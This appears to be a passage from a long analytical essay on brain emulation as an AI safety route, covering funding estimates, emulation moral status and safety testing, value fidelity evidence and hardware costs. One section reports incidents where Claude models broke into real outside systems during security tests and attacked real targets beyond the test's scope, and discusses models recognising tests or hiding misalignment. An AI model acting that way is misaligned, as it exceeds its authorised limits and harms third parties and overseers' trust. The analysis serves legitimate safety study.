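Even in the best case, then, $100 million would raise the chance of getting emulations before the collapse by less than one percentage point. The memo uses 0.3 percentage points as a more typical figure. It multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that world politics would then allow a moratorium, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. By this estimate, the $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

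Nearly all these inputs are guesses. There is an argument for the build time, but both 10% chances are round numbers, and the memo calls the ten-point reduction in risk very poorly constrained. The 0.3 months comes from guessing how much time all emulation research before AGI would save, then attributing a share of that to the $100 million. Raising both 10% chances to 30% would make the answer nine times larger. The model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for deciding whether to spend the money.

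It also leaves out the option of strengthening the moratorium. Countries that could agree on a moratorium could also extend it, and six more months would help far more than finishing an emulation nine days sooner.

### What would reopen the question

The strongest reply is that governments might stop AI development before AI can do most of the work on emulation. Emulation would then take decades, and early funding could save more time. If it would take 20 years and funding brought it forward by one year, the same formula gives a maximum gain of 12/(2.718 × 240), or about 1.8%, which is twice the memo's best case. But this maximum requires a moratorium that lasts 20 years on average, which would have only a 37% chance of lasting until emulation arrived. Anyone who supports emulation for safety reasons therefore has to explain how such a long pause would hold.

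AI might also speed up neuroscience well before it can replace neuroscientists, and estimates in this field can change quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust projected that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human checking alone. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER. He doubts that AI will speed up emulation as a whole by as much, because it involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them slow laboratory work.

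*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI about one proposed crash programme, including whether the barcoding of neurons would delay it. More money might help, since the memo estimates that the world spends only tens of millions of dollars a year specifically on emulation. But such a small field would have to train people and build laboratories before it could spend a sudden billion dollars well, and the memo's author expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

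AI progress could also stall. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that if making AI systems larger stops improving them, further progress may depend on insights from the human brain, so emulation research is a sensible hedge for the next decade. AI has not stalled so far. If it did, emulation would have more time to catch up, but that is also when AI developers would gain the most from its partial results.

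## The case that emulations are persons and need their own law

An emulation might be able to suffer even if it arrives too late to help control AI. If it is a person, its makers owe it far more than they owe an ordinary program, and several philosophers think it would need protection. But many of the measures that make powerful software safe would be cruel or criminal if done to a person.

### What it would take to make Emma safe

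Bradley and Saad argue that it is hard to avoid both unsafe AI and mistreated AI. To make a powerful mind safe, developers must align it, which means giving it goals compatible with human values, but the usual ways of doing this would wrong a mind that had interests of its own.

In their example, OpenMind builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. Averaging so many brains produces a mind that can barely think. The engineers adjust her for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she is as coherent as someone dreaming, and for another million or so before she thinks clearly. Safety testing then begins, and it wrongs her in several ways.

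- Deception. Emma could behave well during a test just to get released, as a prisoner might, so a test that she recognises proves little. OpenMind therefore stages false escapes and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies.
- Altering her values. When Emma makes a bad choice, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain model and test her again. If she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI, they delete the belief.
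- Confinement. Emma has an ordinary adult's understanding of the world, so she can work out that she is locked up. At first she says she wants to leave, and she has done nothing to deserve imprisonment.
- Deletion. The process creates and destroys many versions of Emma. OpenMind can't easily plead self-defence, because it created her knowing the danger, and many of the versions it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone.

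Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs, including constant surveillance, unpaid work and denying Emma a say in the laws that govern her. They add that she might suffer in ways no human ever has, which nobody would know to look for.

Fixing one wrong often causes another. Backups would save some versions from deletion but leave OpenMind with more minds that it had no right to create. Emma can't give informed consent to a test that works only if she doesn't know about it. The engineers could shape her to welcome her treatment, but she would not have agreed to the shaping. A pleasant life afterwards would not excuse this treatment either, just as having got a colleague a pay rise does not excuse punching her. Rewarding one copy also does nothing for another that no longer exists.

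Companies would create the race they fear if each one built emulations to stop a less scrupulous rival from building them first and treating them even worse. OpenMind might give this reason, but every other company could give it too.

Bradley and Saad do not predict that a typical emulation would go through all this. Emma goes through millions of years of adjustment because of her composite origin, whereas an accurate copy of one adult would think coherently from the start. It might need little reshaping if it also had decent values. Its makers would still want to keep it locked up until they knew how it behaved when it thought nobody was watching.

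### Virtual mice and failed copies

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy: researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental life as the real one, and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence against this. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives examples of such evidence. If the electrical activity in the model looked nothing like the animal's, the model would not be close enough to worry about. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model was probably not conscious, though he finds this case more worrying. Following the principle would change little for people who model flies, because laboratory rules barely restrict what researchers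 do to real insects, but it would constrain anyone emulating a mouse much more. Some of the kindness would be easy to provide, though, since a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

Failed human emulations would be much harder to deal with. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that if it is wrong to let a brain-damaged person die, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation with the same damage. A laboratory could end up caring for many emulation "patients" that used a lot of computing power, had no realistic hope of a cure, and from which it learned nothing. Sandberg leaves open whether scientists could store them while working on a better version.

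The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks this is a reason not to start. In a passage in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental impairments in order to study their development. No ethics committee in a democracy should approve such a project. Even the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the technology's ethical problems. A rule that applied only to accurate copies would therefore exclude the minds most likely to suffer.

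### Would a faithful emulation be conscious?

These arguments assume that an emulation is someone who can be wronged. The usual reason to think so is that brain cells obey physical laws, so a computer can in principle calculate what they do. If consciousness comes from the way a brain's parts affect one another, a program with the same organisation should be conscious too.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum disputes the last step. According to Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Mandelbaum argues that consciousness might depend on the material that brains use, for example on the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have no experiences, or it might have them only if it copied the brain in much finer detail than a model built from neurons and synapses does.

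Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will start to learn something relevant when they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious. But a faithful copy would say yes whether or not it was conscious, because it would reproduce whatever made the original person say so. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson's response to Mandelbaum, argues that doubt about whether emulations are conscious comes from how little anyone knows about which things are conscious, if two creatures can behave identically and only one has experiences.

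Governments would have to decide without knowing whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%, and they argue that even a 1% chance means OpenMind must justify what it does to her. The last stage of her testing takes about ten billion subjective years across many copies. At 1%, that is an expected 100 million years of a person's life under such treatment. Even if expected values shouldn't decide the matter, a 1% risk of serious harm is still more than any airline may impose on its passengers.

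This seems right as a case for caution, but a 1% chance less clearly justifies full legal personhood, which would give an emulation powers over other people as well as protection from them.

### Would it be the same person?

Many people who hope to live on as an emulation assume the emulation would be them. The main argument against this is that a computer could run the same scan twice. The two copies would become different people once their experiences diverged, so they could not both be the original, and neither would have a better claim to be. If the scan left the original alive, few people would think that person had moved into the computer, and it is hard to see why killing the original would change that.

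*Head in the Cloud*, a forum essay, gives a different reason, which is that an upload would not capture how a living brain keeps changing. A commenter replied that somebody could build an emulation that does change, which answers the essay's objection but not the one about two copies. The copy's own opinion would not help much either. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, pointed out that a faithful copy of somebody enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, share that enthusiasm.

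Most protections do not depend on whether an emulation is the same person as the original. Torturing an emulation would be just as bad if it were a new person with somebody else's memories. Identity matters mainly for consent and for what the emulation inherits.

Sandberg likens a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. If the emulation is the same person as the volunteer, the volunteer accepts a very risky procedure in the hope of living longer, and can perhaps agree in advance to some of the later tests. If the emulation is somebody new, the volunteer dies, and their consent covers the scan but not the tests, because the emulation never agreed to anything. Emma's position is even worse, because thousands of people agreed to have their brains scanned but none of them could consent for her.

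Copies also don't fit laws that assume each person exists once. Sandberg asks whether both copies of a person are bound by a contract the original signed, whether both are still married, and whether both are guilty of the original's crimes. They might share the original's property equally, but it is unclear whether an inactive backup should get a share. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from yesterday's backup loses a day, which Sandberg considers much less bad than dying. He leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if it will be restored from a backup, which current rules on self-experimentation would forbid.

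### Chomanski on protecting the powerless

Even a healthy emulation with full legal rights would be at the mercy of whoever ran the computer. Chomanski counts a person as extremely vulnerable to someone else if only that other person can provide something they need to flourish, and is free to withhold it. Small children are in roughly this position, but they grow out of it. An emulation might have an adult's mind and still be this vulnerable forever, without ever having agreed to it.

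Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to create such a being by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would carry an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, change its personality or kill it at any time. Accepting the offer would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and monstrous if everyone were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing his power, so Chomanski thinks the problem is mostly one of designing institutions.

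Governments could license people who create emulations, monitor them and punish abuse. Chomanski prefers this to a ban, which would give up the benefits of emulation and could drive the work onto a black market. But he doubts that it would work well, since inspectors and licensing officials are no more virtuous than scientists. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg's proposal that emulations should own their hardware, perhaps with encryption to keep intruders out, also needs somebody trustworthy to enforce it.

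Chomanski would instead give emulations a choice of protectors. They could pay competing security companies out of their wages and switch if the service was bad. They could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. Somebody who expected to survive as an emulation could sign a contract with a security company before the scan. Emulated cats and dogs can't sign contracts, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

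Competition would help an emulation that earned good money and could leave. But Hanson expects wages close to the cost of hardware, which would leave little to spend on protection, and an emulation could not switch hosts unless its current host released the program. The right to leave also poses a safety risk, because a dangerous emulation could move to whichever country monitored it least. Public inspection would still be necessary for the emulations that most need protection, which are those that are poor, damaged or under suspicion.

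### Does a person need a separate law?

An emulation could be a person without needing a law of its own. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to Antony, an imagined near-future AI that developers train on data. Antony can see, hear, act and keep learning. He also has a global workspace, a hub that broadcasts information to the rest of the system, which is enough for consciousness according to a leading theory. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, and that training them by reward or restricting their behaviour could harm them. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will by 2050. If any such system can suffer, a law that protected only emulations would leave it unprotected because of its origin.

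Bradley and Saad's proposals do not depend on a system's origin. They suggest prohibiting certain designs that show signs of consciousness, or taxing each system according to how strongly it shows those signs, multiplied by how badly its owner would be treating it if it had interests. Either rule could cover both Emma and Antony.

Supporters of separate treatment can reply that an emulation offers better evidence of a mind than a language model does. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute (2023), the philosopher Robert Long presents emulations as an "easy case" for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans. A language model has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings, so what it says about its own feelings shows little about what is happening inside it. Its makers might also train it to deny having experiences, to avoid regulation or controversy, as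 *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) warns. An emulation has the same internal organisation as a human brain, which is the best evidence of a mind possible without living tissue.

How much an emulation's likeness to the brain strengthens its case depends on the theory of consciousness. Neither an emulation nor a trained model is conscious if consciousness requires living cells, and both could be if humanlike behaviour is enough. The likeness distinguishes them on theories in which internal organisation matters but the material does not. Those theories have many supporters, so the law could reasonably presume, as a starting point, that an accurate human emulation has interests, and require specific evidence that other systems do. Strong evidence that a trained model has interests should be able to count as much as that presumption.

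*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) sets a much higher standard, arguing that a machine's inherent qualities can't justify full legal personality until it demonstrably experiences the world and feels obligation. An emulation could never demonstrate this to somebody who shared Mandelbaum's doubts, so the standard would leave Emma unprotected however human she was. A statute that protected only copies of particular people would also exclude her, and Schons expects the first human models to be generic.

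Giving emulations the same rights as humans would not work either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people will have no legal rights by default, and that many human rights make no sense for them. It presents a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue, partly because a mind with lawful ways to get what it wants has less reason to seize power. But it warns that some rights would make a takeover easier. A right to have children, for instance, means something very different for software, which can reproduce exactly and very fast, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes.

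Some rules would apply only to emulation. A trained model has no brain that scanning must destroy, no spouse, no estate and no earlier self who signed a contract. Emulation therefore needs its own laws on consent to scanning, control of the scan and the legal status of copies. Protections against suffering, deletion or forced changes to the mind need not be specific to emulation, because they matter just as much for any other system that turns out to have interests.

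### Safety measures that might be crimes

If the law treated an emulation as a person, a safety team that tested and restarted it without consent, as Salamon proposed, might be guilty of unlawful imprisonment, and deleting the copies afterwards might be homicide.

Some precautions would still be allowed. Governments already quarantine healthy people for limited periods and vet applicants for sensitive jobs. A court could allow the temporary confinement of an emulation on similar grounds, and a laboratory could pause a dangerous copy instead of deleting it if somebody had a duty to restart it one day. It is much harder to find a precedent for staging false escapes or rewriting an innocent adult's beliefs, which are the measures that would reveal and correct hidden motives.

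Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating minds like Emma until somebody has a plan for making them safe without mistreating them. They favour a moratorium on more advanced emulations and trained models, though they admit it may be unrealistic. A strict law for emulations alone could backfire by making trained or brain-like AI cheaper to develop by comparison. Bradley and Saad also warn that the less a mind resembles a human one, the harder it is to recognise when something is hurting it.

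Protecting emulations would weaken the case for developing them first. Supporters want minds that supervisors can test thoroughly and correct, but a person with rights could refuse to be tested or corrected. Supervisors would then have to rely much more on the emulation having good values from the start.

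## Would an emulation keep the values of the person copied?

An emulation would have trustworthy values from the start only if four claims are all true.

1. The scan captures whatever in the brain carries the person's values.
2. The model runs and learns as that brain would have done.
3. The values survive life as software.
4. The person's values were good enough to trust with great power.

If each of the four claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. The 80% is an illustration, and the evidence varies a lot from claim to claim. Neurologists know a fair amount about how character changes when a brain's chemistry or tissue changes. Nobody has lived as software, so the evidence for the third claim comes from people in prisons and mock spacecraft.

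### What a scan would have to capture

Nobody knows exactly which features of a brain carry a person's values. Some are probably synapses changed by experience, since people learn loyalties and principles. If Byrnes is right about innate drives, others are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both depend on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust how large groups of neurons respond. Electron microscopes miss most of this chemistry, so a map made from their images could have every connection right and still not show how strongly the brain responds to dopamine.

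Parkinson's disease shows how much errors in copying brain chemistry could matter. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The largest study of these impulse-control disorders covered 3,090 patients. The researchers, who had support from a manufacturer, picked patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. The medical news site MDedge reported that 17% of patients taking agonists had a disorder at the time, compared with 7% of those not taking them. The rates of pathological gambling were 3.5% and 1.6%. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470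 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% compared with 6.9%.

Doctors chose which patients got agonists, so other differences between the patients might explain part of the gap. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) provides better evidence that the drugs are responsible. It followed patients for up to five years, 411 of them according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. About 46% developed a disorder during that time. Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists.

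A connectome of a Parkinson's patient taking a dopamine agonist might look much the same on and off the drug. A team that set an emulation's response to dopamine slightly too high could therefore produce a copy that kept the person's memories but had a new gambling habit. But most patients on agonists had no impulse control disorder at any one time. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with disorders were more likely to have been impulsive before they fell ill. The same modelling error might thus be harmless or serious, depending on who was copied.

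The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives other examples of small biological changes that alter the mind, but one is weak. The memo says that a one-letter change in the protein sequence of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. Egan and colleagues (2001) did find that this variant explained about 4% of the variation in errors on a card-sorting test. But when Barnett and colleagues (2008) pooled the later studies, they found little if any effect on thinking.

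The memo's example of antidepressants that act on serotonin has better support. Crockett and colleagues (2015) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of either a placebo or citalopram, which is one of these drugs. The volunteers could then pay to reduce the number of electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. Those on the placebo paid about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger, and those on citalopram paid about 73 pence. This is one laboratory study, but it found that a single dose changed something close to a moral value.

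### Damage that an easy test would miss

Brain injuries can change how people treat others while leaving their intelligence almost intact. Much of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients with damage there, 12 with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people on 50 written dilemmas. The six patients mostly had normal intelligence and could still state social and moral rules, but reports from their families suggested they had lost much of their empathy and guilt.

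The six patients answered most of the dilemmas like everyone else. They all refused, for example, to abandon a baby to avoid the work of caring for it. They differed from the others on 13 hard cases, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. Their odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only six patients. But *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain injuries, reports similar results from several studies, and also that patients with this damage tend to judge an act by its result and overlook what the person meant to do.

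Answers to imaginary dilemmas may not predict behaviour, so a larger study that measured real effort is more useful. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest, or squeeze a handgrip hard to earn money for themselves or for a stranger. The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups, but roughly a quarter less for the stranger. An emulation with the same fault could do excellent work and pass an ethics quiz while caring less about other people.

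The changes can go in different directions. In Lockwood and colleagues' study, damage near the midline made patients less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients with injuries elsewhere. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save others. Testers would therefore need to look for any change from the original, including changes that seemed to make the copy kinder.

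Eth answers such worries by arguing that brains keep working despite small disturbances, and there is good evidence for this. Patients with damage outside the ventromedial region responded much like healthy people in both the Koenigs and Lockwood studies.

This resilience is better evidence that an imperfect emulation would function than that it would keep the person's values. An injury also damages only one place, and the surrounding brain can adapt by learning. A modelling error, such as a wrong equation for one type of neuron, would affect every neuron of that type at once, which is more like taking a drug that never wears off. The Parkinson's patients are therefore probably a better guide to the effects of modelling errors than people who have survived injuries.

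### Passing for a minute and failing over a month

A person's behaviour over the next minute depends mostly on fast electrical signals passing through existing synapses. A model with fixed synapses can reproduce that behaviour. It might recognise a friend, defend the person's political opinions and refuse to hurt anyone, using only what the brain had learned before the scan. A tester who talked to it for a minute might find nothing wrong.

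In a month, the person copied would make promises, learn which colleagues to trust, and perhaps regret a decision. These experiences change synapses, so a model with fixed synapses would keep no trace of similar experiences. It might still value loyalty, but it could not be loyal to anyone it had met since the scan, or learn that one of its plans had hurt somebody.

Adding learning solves this only if the update rules are right. Suppose a faulty rule makes an emulation less trusting by 0.05 standard deviations a day, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people. Nobody would notice after a day. But the same rule operates whenever the emulation learns, so the errors may keep pointing in the same direction:

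steady error after *n* days = 0.05 × *n*

After 30 days, the shift would be 1.5 standard deviations, enough to make an average person less trusting than about 93% of people. Random errors would partly cancel and grow only as 0.05 × √*n*, reaching about 0.27 in the same time. The numbers are invented, but they show why a good test result on the first day is weak evidence about the thirtieth. According to the 2026 memo, somewhat wrong update rules would probably act like long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person with altered emotions and personality.

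Fixed synapses make the model safer in one way, because it cannot learn bad values. Supervisors could restart it from the same saved state for each short task, much as Shulman imagines employers doing. But it could not spend years on AI safety research, the work Salamon wanted emulations to do.

A rule that required "high fidelity" would therefore have to specify how long the emulation must stay faithful and in what respects. Zanichelli and colleagues give separate scales for how long an emulation can learn, from seconds to years, and how much of a personality it shows, from none to a complete profile. They do not discuss how to preserve a personality.

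### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Teams that cannot measure part of a brain may train a substitute for it. For example, if nobody knows how a certain type of neuron changes over a day, engineers could replace it with an adjustable network and train that network until the whole model behaves as a person should. Teams building human emulations will be tempted to do something like this, because nobody can record every neuron in a human brain.

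The 2026 essay against emulation research objects that every substitute weakens the reason for trusting the result. People who trust an emulation do so because its builders copied the parts that make a person decent, even if nobody understands how those parts work. A trained substitute isn't copied from those parts. Many networks that behave the same during training could behave differently in a new situation, which is the usual worry about trained AI. The essay describes a hypothetical model that is just like a human for 30 seconds but becomes more alien as it learns, because its learning rules are not human.

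The objection is strong, but it applies to some substitutes much more than others. If engineers train a part to match recordings from real neurons, and it then predicts how those neurons respond to stimulation that was not in the training data, there is decent evidence that it works like the real thing. There is almost no such evidence if they only adjust the part until the whole emulation says sensible things. The part's location also matters. A trained replacement for the retina is unlikely to change what the emulation cares about, but one for the ventromedial cortex or the hypothalamus could.

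Builders could help regulators by listing which parts of an emulation they trained and on what data. If those parts included the circuits for emotion or the rules for learning, regulators would have little reason to trust the emulation more than AI built from scratch.

### Isolation and life as software

Even a perfect copy would wake up without its body, perhaps without its family, and aware that somebody else could pause or delete it. The nearest human evidence comes from people in long confinement. Basner and colleagues (2014) studied six men who spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and two were involved in most of the conflicts. Two others had no noticeable problems. Six volunteers are too few to predict much, but their reactions varied widely even though they had been carefully chosen.

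Studies of solitary confinement are larger, but their findings conflict. The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian (1983) interviewed a small group of prisoners in Massachusetts and described hallucinations, paranoia and violent impulses. O'Keefe and colleagues (2010) followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that, on average, those in isolation did not get worse. Critics say that some prisoners in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation, which would hide its effects.

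These studies mainly measured distress, so they do not show whether isolated people become less kind or honest once they have company again. An emulation also need not be alone, since its hosts could give it visitors, other emulations and a comfortable virtual home. There is no human evidence on some of the stranger parts of its life, such as meeting its own copies or losing a day after a restart. If Shulman is right about competition, the emulations that adapt best may care least about things their originals valued.

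The third claim is therefore mostly untested. A well-treated emulation would probably keep its main values for weeks or months, as people do after emigrating or becoming disabled. There is much less reason to be confident that it would keep them through centuries of experience, which no human mind has had.

### What power does to people

Salamon and Eth would choose whom to copy. They therefore need some way to tell who would stay trustworthy with far more power than anyone has held before, but they do not need the average person to be trustworthy.

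The most famous evidence that power corrupts is poor. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners so badly that the psychologist Philip Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used the archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards. Studies that make people feel powerful for a few minutes have problems too. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that standing in an expansive pose raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with nearly five times as many people and found neither effect.

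Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let some participants decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could take extra money by choosing options that reduced the group's total. Among 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options did this more often. A second experiment with 240 people followed leaders over time. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

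DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* that power made people less selfish if being moral was very important to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it was not. This offers some hope for carefully selecting whom to copy. But part of the study also relied on making people feel powerful briefly, so it needs the same caution as the work on posing.

It would be a mistake to generalize far from either result, since the participants played for small sums and the experiments soon ended. Together, the results suggest that screening would help, but that a good record in ordinary life would not be enough. An emulation that could outthink its supervisors would also lack many of the checks that keep powerful people honest today, such as elections, rivals and old age.

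### How trained models compare

Emulation and other AI could be compared more fairly by how much evidence developers could have about each before they had to rely on it. Supporters of emulation often compare a perfect copy of a good person with today's flawed AI systems instead.

Trained models already have a detailed grasp of human values from text. Developers can also run a model millions of times, and so examine it more thoroughly than anyone could examine a human candidate for emulation. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what the models did). A first scan flagged 9.2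 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Such searches can miss incidents. In the same investigation, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident occurred in one of those tests.

Knowing what people value also does not guarantee acting on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute later replayed one scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked no less often,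 even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The patients in Koenigs and colleagues' study could likewise state moral rules that had lost some of their emotional force.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals) across most situations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report, which lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than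 Anthropic believes.

An emulation could also tell when it was being tested, as an intelligent adult can. But it would have two advantages over a trained model. Testers could compare it with the original person, whose friends, colleagues and decisions they knew about. If the copy was accurate, its concern for others would also come from the same mechanisms as a human's.

Testing an emulation on the scale that Anthropic tests Claude would be very expensive and, if the emulation is a person, probably wrong. According to the 2026 memo, developers have also studied the insides of language models far more than they could study the first emulation. An accurate copy of a well-chosen person would probably give better evidence of good motives than a trained model does. But a first attempt, with guessed chemistry and trained parts, would probably give worse evidence than a trained model, because nobody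 would know how human it was or have much experience with its faults.

### A test of inherited values

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to test emulations. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as prediction of brain activity. The Carboncopies Foundation says that nobody yet has a validated working model of any brain. It is organising a Brain Emulation Challenge that uses synthetic brain data, which lets the organisers know the right answer and check whether a team has recovered it.

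A test of value inheritance in humans could build on these ideas.

1. For at least a year before the scan, researchers record how the volunteer behaves. They use hard moral dilemmas, tasks that take real effort to help a stranger, and reports from family and colleagues. They repeat the measurements to learn how much the volunteer varies from month to month.
2. An independent group keeps most of the results secret, so that the builders cannot adjust the emulation to match them.
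3. The emulation takes the same tests soon after it starts. It passes if it differs from the volunteer no more than the volunteer differed from one month to another, and if it resembles the volunteer more than it resembles similar people.
4. It then lives and learns for at least several months, and the testers repeat everything. Living volunteers in similar surroundings show how much change is normal, because the scan has destroyed the original's brain.
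5. The testers check the mechanisms too. For example, they could simulate a small dose of citalopram and see whether the emulation changes in the way people do.

The builders would first have to pass a version of this test with animals, including animals that live in groups and help each other. The human version would need the volunteer's consent before the scan and the emulation's consent afterwards. An emulation could refuse, which would leave the question unanswered.

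A pass would be good evidence for the first two claims and some evidence for the third, over the months the test covered. It would not rule out rare failures. If an emulation behaves well in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 perfect trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures if its copies made a million similar decisions. Running the same trial on 1,000 identical copies would not help much, because they would tend to make the same choice.

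The test would provide the least evidence about the fourth claim. Testers could watch the emulation manage money or supervise other people, but it would know that they could still switch it off. To find out how it behaves when nobody can switch it off, they would have to give it that much power.

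## How fast, how numerous and how easily stolen or coerced emulations would be

The harm an emulation could do with bad values, or the good it could do with decent ones, depends on how fast it runs, how many copies there are and who controls them. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition calculates that today's chips could run only a few emulations, slowly and at very high cost. Most older arguments about emulation assume instead that copies would be fast, cheap and plentiful.

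### What one emulation would cost to run

The memo counts hardware in H100s, Nvidia AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its brain model has 170 trillion synapses and advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

If the program updated every synapse at every step, the chips would spend most of their time fetching data from memory, and one emulation would need 400,000 to a million of them. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all those updates would change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it, which by the memo's estimate would cut the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory capacity would then be the limit, because the chips must hold data for every synapse, even when inactive.

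1. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.
2. An emulation that can learn must also store things like each synapse's recent activity, which roughly doubles the total to 5 petabytes.
3. Storing some of the numbers less precisely cuts this to about 3.5 petabytes, or 4.5 if the numbers that control learning need full precision.
4. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 3.5 petabytes fill about 44,000 chips.

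The memo's central figure is only 20,000 chips, because it also assumes that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses.

| Synapses deleted | Memory | H100s, rounded | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

According to the memo, nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain model. Anyone who wants an emulation because of its values has a particular reason to keep all the synapses, so $80,000 an hour may be the better figure for a faithful copy.

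Even at $40,000 an hour, running one emulation for a year would cost $350 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts. At that average power per H100 equivalent, running the emulation on 20,000 H100s would take about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

### Five times human speed, or a thousand

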